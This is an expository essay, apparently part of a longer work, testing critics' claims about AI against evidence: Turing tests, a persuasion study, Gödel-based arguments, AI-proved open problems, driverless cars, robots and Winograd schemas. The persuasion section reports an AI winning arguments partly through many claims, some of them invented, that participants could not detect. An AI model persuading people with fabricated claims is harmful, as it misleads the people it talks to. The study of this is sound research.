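His 70% is an easy standard to meet, however. Prolific workers playing against ELIZA were right 73% of the time, so a program from 1966 nearly met it. Some of them thought ELIZA was the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. An interrogator in 2000 could not have compared it with chatbots like ChatGPT.

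### Longer tests, another language and speech

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games because five minutes is short. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona over a real person in 59% of 150 games, LLaMA-3.1-405B in 56% of 151 and ELIZA in 17% of 95.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish, described in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and three were undecided. With so few judges, the result doesn't rule out that people could identify the human about two-thirds of the time.

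The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write instructions for an imitator, rather than writing a persona themselves. They added only a target length, to match the human's answers. At least for newer models, this weakens the objection that a model passes only because people tell it how.

The games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant was also answering someone else's questions, and judges asked only about five questions on average. The games are therefore weak evidence about long conversations. In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on a much harder test, in which each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours. Kapor bet that no machine will pass by 2029, arguing that people draw on the experience of having a body. Jones and Bergen also suggest testing for an hour or more, using experts in AI or psychology as judges, and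 letting judges practise with feedback.

People still recognise machines in other settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes timed group discussions in which people identified the AI participants with high confidence. The machines' messages were more than three times as long as people's, which may have given them away. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test of spoken conversation, whereas Turing had his players type so that the voice would not matter. No system passed for human more than 38% of the time, while human speakers were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer the best available.

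### What a pass shows

Interrogators chose GPT-4o as the human about as often as they chose ELIZA, although GPT-4o can discuss almost any subject and ELIZA can do little more than rephrase what it is told. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a machine converses. A machine can even lose by knowing too much, since interrogators tended to be right when they chose a witness for *not* knowing something that an AI should know.

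Descartes asked that a machine answer the sense of whatever people say to it, not that it pass for a person. Language models do this every day while openly identifying themselves as machines. They make mistakes, but so do the dull people who he thought could meet this standard. He was wrong that no machine could do it, whatever one thinks of the Turing test.

To pass the test, a machine only has to fit the interrogator's idea of a person at least as well as a real person does, so the result depends partly on that idea. Most interrogators relied on small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. In the Finnish test, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, and only two of those were correct. The model was usually the one writing colloquially. Judges may do better once they learn that slang doesn't show that the writer is human.

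French could fairly object that nobody in these experiments used his method. It compares dozens of ratings with a sample collected in advance, which is very different from asking a stranger about their day. The nearest evidence is mixed. In the 2024 study, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, but in the three-party games this was among the least effective strategies. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

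French's premise that the associations come only from living a human life looks weaker. In 2001 Peter Turney answered some of French's own sample questions using only word statistics from a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. People's associations with purses, weapons and film stars leave traces in what they write. A well-prepared interrogator might still expose a current model with enough such questions, but that would show that the model differs from people, and French himself thought such differences were a poor guide to intelligence.

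### Persuasion

A better way to measure conversational ability is to give the machine a goal to achieve by talking. Persuasion is a demanding example, because a persuader has to answer objections as the other person raises them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

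| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

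The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and the best performers won up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

The researchers also tested whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

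When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to conversations with a friend or doctor, or to face-to-face conversations.

The AI sent messages averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54, so it did not win by seeming human. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters but did not fall behind them.

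## Mathematics, and the claim that proof needs insight

Translation and conversation depend on knowledge of the world, but pure mathematics needs very little of it. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. Critics still doubted that machines could do mathematics, and they made two claims, one much stronger than the other.

Dreyfus accepted that programs could prove theorems in areas where a fixed procedure settles every question. For the rest of mathematics, he said the suitable method was "intuition and calculation", and he thought digital computers could supply only the calculation. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose went much further, arguing that no computer program can match a person's mathematical insight.

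### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a program, F, can prove exactly those statements about whole numbers that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. Gödel showed how to construct, from the rules of F, a statement G about whole numbers that is true if and only if F never proves it.
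3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves two contradictory statements, then it never proves G. (A proof of G would be something F could verify step by step, so F would also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G.)
4. So G is true, and the mathematician, who can follow this reasoning, knows that it is.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.
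6. The same reasoning works for any program, so no program can prove everything that the mathematician can.

The standard objection, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that step 3 establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To prove G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's own reasoning about numbers, and it might be as long and complicated as a description of a brain. Gödel also proved that a consistent program of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If the mathematician's abilities are those of F, the mathematician can't prove F's consistency either.

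People can be badly wrong about whether their reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he found evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose replied that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that they can know that the principles they accept on reflection are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that assuming a reasoner knows its own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. If so, the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no evidence that human reasoning is beyond machines.

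Even if the argument worked, it would predict very little about mathematical research. Nearly all published theorems follow from a standard list of axioms. A simple program could write out every possible proof from those axioms, shortest first, and eventually reach each of these theorems. It would take far too long, but Gödel's theorem is not about speed. The argument predicts only that a machine will fail at statements like G, or perhaps at recognising new axioms. Machines' decades of failure to prove a famous conjecture, and any later success, are therefore not evidence for or against Lucas and Penrose. Research mathematics is a much better test of Dreyfus's claim.

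### Early forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Programs had already proved known theorems. Dreyfus noted that a program by Hao Wang, which used an exact procedure and no rules of thumb, took under five minutes to prove all 52 theorems that the Logic Theorist had attempted.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959 seemed to go further. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, wrote that it had discovered a new proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, which the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Unlike the usual school proof, the program's proof doesn't need an extra line down the middle of the triangle. It compares a triangle ABC, in which AB = AC, with its mirror image, ACB. The sides match, since AB = AC, AC = AB and BC = CB, so the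 two triangles are identical and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

The proof is elegant, but Dreyfus found that people already attributed it to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that they were not yet doing so.

Simon's ten years also passed without a computer proving an important theorem. Perhaps the earliest good candidate came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. EQP was a symbolic program, and it found the proof after searching for about eight days. Simon's prediction was therefore about thirty years too early, as it had been for chess, and few mathematicians would have called even this theorem important.

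Proofs are hard to search for because, unlike chess, mathematics has no short list of legal moves. Someone writing a proof can use any known theorem or introduce any new number, shape or function. Most of these choices don't lead to a proof, and people call it insight when someone picks one that does.

### Proposing and checking

The methods that eventually worked divide the job between a program that proposes steps and a program that checks them.

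The proposer is a language model trained on a lot of mathematics and computer code. The checker is often Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a bad guess wastes time but does no other harm.

An invented example is the task of proving that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. This means that for each *n*, there is a whole number *k* with *n*² + *n* = 2*k*.

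1. The model proposes *k* = *n*². This would require *n*² + *n* = 2*n*², which is false when *n* is 2, so the checker rejects it.
2. The model proposes induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and then showing that if it holds for *n*, it holds for *n* + 1. The checker accepts the plan and now has two smaller goals.
3. For 0, the model proposes *k* = 0. The checker confirms that 0² + 0 = 2 × 0.
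4. For *n* + 1, the model may assume that *n*² + *n* = 2*k*. It proposes *k* + *n* + 1 as the new number. The checker expands (*n* + 1)² + (*n* + 1) into (*n*² + *n*) + 2*n* + 2, replaces the bracket with 2*k*, and gets 2(*k* + *n* + 1). The proof is complete.

The ideas in this proof are to use induction and to try *k* + *n* + 1. No rule determines either choice, but checking them is routine.

Models get better at proposing solutions through reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to a correct result more likely. AlphaGo improved in much the same way by playing against itself. If the model writes in Lean, the proof checker tests whether the proof is correct. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, although a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method with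 Lean proofs in place of games.

Dreyfus's "intuition and calculation" describes this arrangement quite well. A checker given random proposals would find almost no proofs, so the model does a job that he assigned to intuition. As with Go, he seems to have been right that the task needs something like intuition but wrong that digital computers couldn't provide it.

### From competitions to open problems

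The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the programs needed up to three days for some. In 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit, which was enough for gold.

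The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, rose even faster, from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the problems in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't explain most of a gap that large.

Somebody already knows the answers to all these problems. Open problems are a better test because a model cannot have memorised their solutions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten more results followed in August.

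OpenAI made a much bigger claim on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system had proved that a flow can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this by far the most important proof an AI had found, if it held up.

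International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion pieces of text. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

Mathematicians have since found that the result is narrower than it sounds. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the proof makes the fluid blow up by applying a contrived external force. The institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but most experts wanted to know what happens without one. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. The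 model had still proved something very hard, and the mismatch came from how people had written the problem.

*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

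### The manuscripts of October 2026 and after

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof took. The release shows that the model can solve many open problems with relatively little computing, but for most of the problems it tried, it produced nothing OpenAI thought worth publishing.

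OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error ruined an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 are a small share of the total, but people had hardly begun to read the manuscripts, and only some came with Lean proofs.

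More claims followed. Some of the main ones are these:

- The Unique Games Conjecture, from the October release, implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is hard to compute.
- The Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on a certain broad class of problems. An employee of a start-up proved it with a model from Anthropic, as UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports.
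- The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis extends a conjecture of 1859 that is central to the study of prime numbers. In October OpenAI claimed a weak version of the 1859 conjecture. In November Levent Alpöge said that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized one, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, relates.
- VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can work out large determinants quickly, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that they can't do the same for permanents. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says both show that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of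 the table's size, though the proven minimum is still far below the roughly 2^*n* steps that the best known method needs.
- The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables grows with *n*. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. OpenAI claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

The table gives the state of these claims as reports up to early December 2026 describe it.

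| Claim | Machine check | Review by people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, with a force | Lean | Hansen believes the Lean proof solves the problem |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Lean | Almost nobody understood the proof when it appeared |
| Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture | Lean | Aaronson thinks it correct but doesn't fully understand it |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Lean, 17.4 million lines | No independent confirmation reported |
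| VP ≠ VNP | Lean; Anthropic's proof also passed three independent checkers | No full review made public |
| Matrix exponent of 9/4 | Lean, for the main claims | None reported |

(Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) is the source for the checks in the last two rows.)

OpenAI also says it has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and the five physicists examining it want to be convinced before its release, so there is little reason yet to count the result.

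Reading 17.4 million lines of Lean at one line a second, without a break, would take about 200 days. If Lean accepts the proof, a reader mainly needs to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. This is much less work, but people still have to do it, because a mistake in either could mean that the proof doesn't establish the intended result.

Lean's rules and axioms are also a fixed formal system, the kind Gödel's theorem is about. If these proofs are correct, the limits Gödel found did not prevent machines from answering several of the questions mathematicians most wanted to answer.

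### New ideas or old ones

A critic could grant that the proofs are correct and still say that the models only recombine what people had already thought of.

The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description fairly well. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to build a force that makes a fluid blow up, and Howlett describes OpenAI's result as completing that work. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster have accused the company of using their data and ideas, which it denies, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

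The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks different. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards such a proof for much of her career, read it on the night it appeared, and Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and complained that it cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies. But she also said that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers in her field normally use, and called it "alien". (A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to test it for errors.) She has the expertise to judge this, though she had spent only one evening reading the proof.

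Some of the results also contradict what experts expected. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist married to Moshkovitz, posed a problem about quantum computing with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, and the model's answer was the opposite of what most of their colleagues had guessed. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the matrix exponent was 2. He was less surprised by the value of 9/4 than that a machine could prove the exponent is greater than 2 at all, which he had expected to be nearly as hard as the most famous open problem in his field. If these results are right, the models can't have copied the conclusions from the literature, though they may have found the methods there.

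Other mathematicians say it's too early to tell because they have learned so little from the proofs. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Neither doubts that the proof is correct. Their complaint is that mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a theorem is true, as well as that it is true.

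So far, people have also chosen the problems. A model that answers 372 questions from a list of 4,000 hasn't shown that it can think of a question worth asking, which many mathematicians would also count as part of insight. Dreyfus recommended that people find the promising line of attack and leave the detailed work to machines. Moshkovitz similarly hopes that AI will help check and carry out people's creative ideas. With the October manuscripts, the model found the line of attack and people were left to work through the details, which nearly reversed those roles.

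## Driving and manual work, and the claim that skill needs a body

Proofs and conversations are made of symbols, but a driver or a cook has to perceive physical things and move among them. Such work has been much harder to automate, so the critics' predictions about it have been more accurate.

In his later work, Hubert Dreyfus argued that people cope with the world mainly through bodily skills, which a machine without a body could not have. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, used driving as an example. A beginner follows rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour, but an expert who takes a wet bend too fast feels it and eases off without consulting a rule. The brothers concluded that writing down rules would never produce the expert's skill.

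The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that the parts of the brain that sense and move evolved over a billion years, while reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Moravec did not see this difficulty as a permanent limit, and he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

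In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would take over. They thought computers would do best at tasks that people can describe in rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that could reproduce a driver's left turn across oncoming traffic, because the driver takes in so much at once.

### How a driverless car makes the turn

Designs vary, but a car like those of Waymo, the largest American operator, repeats roughly these steps many times a second:

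1. It finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with a detailed stored map of the streets.
2. It measures its surroundings. A laser scanner sends out pulses of light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after 200 billionths of a second, it has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Radar measures speed, and cameras pick up colours, such as those of traffic lights.
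3. Neural networks turn these measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed.
4. Other networks predict several paths that each road user might take over the next few seconds, and give each path a probability.
5. Planning software compares possible paths for the car and chooses one that is safe, legal and reasonably quick.

Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn, and an oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 15 metres a second. The oncoming car will arrive in four seconds. If the turn takes three and a half seconds, the margin is half a second, so the driverless car waits. If the next car is 120 metres away at the same speed, it will arrive in eight seconds, leaving a margin of four and a half seconds, so the driverless car can go.

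This arithmetic is trivial. The hard parts are recognising the oncoming car and predicting whether its driver will speed up, slow down or turn. Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody could discover the full set of rules, but networks learn both tasks from recorded examples, without being given those rules.

People manage the same turn with two eyes and no laser after a few dozen hours of lessons, but they also bring many years' experience of how people and objects move. The cars partly make up for lacking that experience by pooling what they record. Waymo says its software has hundreds of human lifetimes of experience on the road and in simulation, and engineers can correct a mistake in every car at once.

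A Waymo car in a confusing situation can also contact a person for information. The company still counts its cars as autonomous and cites an outside audit that supports this. How often the cars need this help matters for Levy and Murnane's claim, because a car that needed it at every junction would not really be driving itself.

### From the desert to the city

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005. Google started a driverless-car project in 2009. The project later became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

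Many people had expected far more by then. Mitchell lists a 2015 headline in which The Guardian promised readers they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and a 2016 Business Insider forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road a year later, but neither his prediction nor the earlier ones came true.

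Waymo announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, and it had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. In September it added three cities, for a total of 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion in October. Waymo gave over 1.5 million rides in California in September, but *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) notes that nearly half of its miles are driven without a passenger.

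Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows some types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
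| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, using crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers. According to Waymo's summary, one of these papers covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, the same reduction as in the table.

The human figures include a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and about 74% fewer without it. It also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, a comparison that uses no correction.

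The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. That may explain why rear-end crashes fell least in Waymo's table, since a car can do little about the driver behind it.

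The result varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Overall, this is good evidence that the cars crash less than the average driver on these streets. It is weaker evidence that they crash less than careful, sober drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

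It is harder to measure how safely driverless cars make left turns. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars from all American operators with the mix for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless cars' crashes as of the human drivers'. But a language model had sorted the crashes into types, and a cruder check that did not depend on it gave mixed results. The share could also be lower because driverless cars choose routes with fewer left turns. Still, driverless cars do make left turns across traffic, and the crash figures do not suggest that they are especially bad at it.

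### Where driverless cars still fail

Two crashes helped to end self-driving programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. More recently, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not cope with floods.

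The favourable statistics also leave out motorways and come from cities with hardly any snow, so they cover only part of what human drivers do. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. American drivers cause somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only a few deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

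Machines can drive passengers around a mapped city in ordinary weather, but according to IIHS, no vehicle can yet drive itself everywhere a competent person can drive. People still do nearly all the driving. In the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile Waymo drove without a driver.

### Work with the hands

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Factory robots have welded and painted cars for decades, but mostly by repeating fixed movements on parts that always arrive in the same place. Clearing a table is different because the positions of the dishes vary each time.

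Many current robots learn such tasks from demonstrations:

1. A person controls the robot remotely and does the task many times.
2. At each moment, a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the person's command.
3. A neural network learns to predict the command from the images, the positions and a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
4. The robot then carries out the network's predictions.

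Engineers often take a language model already trained on text and pictures and train it to produce movements as well. The model then needs fewer demonstrations to learn, for example, which object is a cup.

The main weakness of this method is that errors accumulate. If the robot's hand drifts slightly, the camera records a view that no demonstration included, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. The problem is worst in long tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a task of 20 steps only 36% of the time.

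Robots can also learn by trial and error in a simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once without breaking anything. Engineers vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random, so that the robot can cope with real conditions that differ from the simulation. This works well for walking but less well for handling objects, because it is hard to simulate how cloth folds or a wet plate slips.

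In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which turns would solve the puzzle. The hand carried them out successfully 60% of the time, and only 20% for the hardest scrambles. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, because working out the solution, which people find difficult, was the easy part for the computer.

Videos of robots doing housework are a poor guide to how well they do it, because a video can show the one attempt that worked, or a person may be controlling the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely helped the humanoid robots that served drinks and chatted with guests. Companies' own trials are better evidence. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where they had not trained, but the company chose the tasks and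 judged the results.

Contests with common rules are more informative. Researchers at Stanford University ran one in 2025 in which programs controlled a simulated two-armed robot through 50 long household tasks, after training on 10,000 human demonstrations. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots may have improved since, and results in a simulation may differ from results in a real home, but a person would score far higher on the real versions of these tasks.

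Automated driving is probably ahead of automated housework because driving is physically simpler. A car only has to steer, speed up and slow down, and it should avoid touching anything. A hand has more than twenty joints and has to touch things. The result depends on their weight, grip and softness, which a camera can't measure directly. Car fleets also record millions of miles of driving, but hardly anyone records what their hands do.

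### What "needs a body" can mean

It is trivially true that a machine needs physical parts to do physical work, since no program can wash a plate without something to hold the plate.

Dreyfus claimed that skills such as driving and manual work come from living in a body like ours. Driverless cars count against this claim for driving. They have a body of a sort, with sensors and wheels, but they have never walked, fallen over or been afraid of a crash. Robots that learn from demonstrations are a less clear case, because they copy movements that people chose using their own bodily skills.

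The boldest claim is that nothing can have concepts, or be intelligent, without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject it. They argue that intelligence needs only grounding, the connection of symbols to the things they are about. (The next section discusses whether words need it.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that has goals, makes predictions, understands causes and learns from experience is intelligent.
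2. Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, as language models show.
3. The other three need grounding, because an agent has to tell good outcomes from bad ones and find out what its actions change.
4. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide this.
5. So intelligence needs grounding but not a body.

As an example, they imagine a program that earns money online by fixing code and selling small pieces of software. A person transfers the money and proves their identity to websites, but only on the program's instructions.

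The first step is the easiest to reject. Ma and Narayanan chose the four properties from what five existing definitions of intelligence require, and someone who thinks intelligence is bodily skill would not accept the list. But they make a good point about the usual evidence that intelligence needs a body. That evidence is that every intelligent thing so far has been a living organism, which is the "biological induction" I. J. Good described in 1962.

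Mitchell summarises better evidence. The brain systems behind thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and abstract thought seems to reuse the brain's bodily "maps". Everyday language is also full of physical metaphors, such as rising prices and warm friends. Many psychologists conclude that human concepts depend on perception, action and emotion.

This evidence supports the premise that people think with their bodies, but it doesn't rule out other ways of thinking. Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can be separated from the rest of human nature. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models now converse well without a body.

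Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how things fall, slip and break, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require it and that programs have already learned something about gravity from images alone. The robots' trouble with housework is consistent with their concession, but a shortage of recordings could also explain it. If a model trained only on video could handle unfamiliar objects as soon as it began controlling a robot, that would suggest the body matters mainly as a source of data.

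## Language models, and the claim that text cannot give common sense or meaning

Critics have doubted that a machine without a body could learn about the physical world from what people have written, because hardly anyone writes down what everyone already knows. People learn about suitcases by packing them, which a program trained on text has never done. Between 2011 and 2023, several critics named sentences or questions that they predicted such a program would get wrong.

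### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Most readers answer "the trophy" without noticing that "it" could also mean the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" makes the suitcase the answer. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing gets half of them right.

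Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), argued that word statistics would not solve these sentences:

1. A clue that ignores the changed word, such as which noun comes first, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them.
2. The two alternative words turn up in similar contexts, so counting their usual neighbours doesn't help. (The designers rejected a pair about a racecar passing a school bus because "racecar" often appears near "fast".)
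3. A contestant who does better than guessing must therefore have worked out what is going on: things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small.

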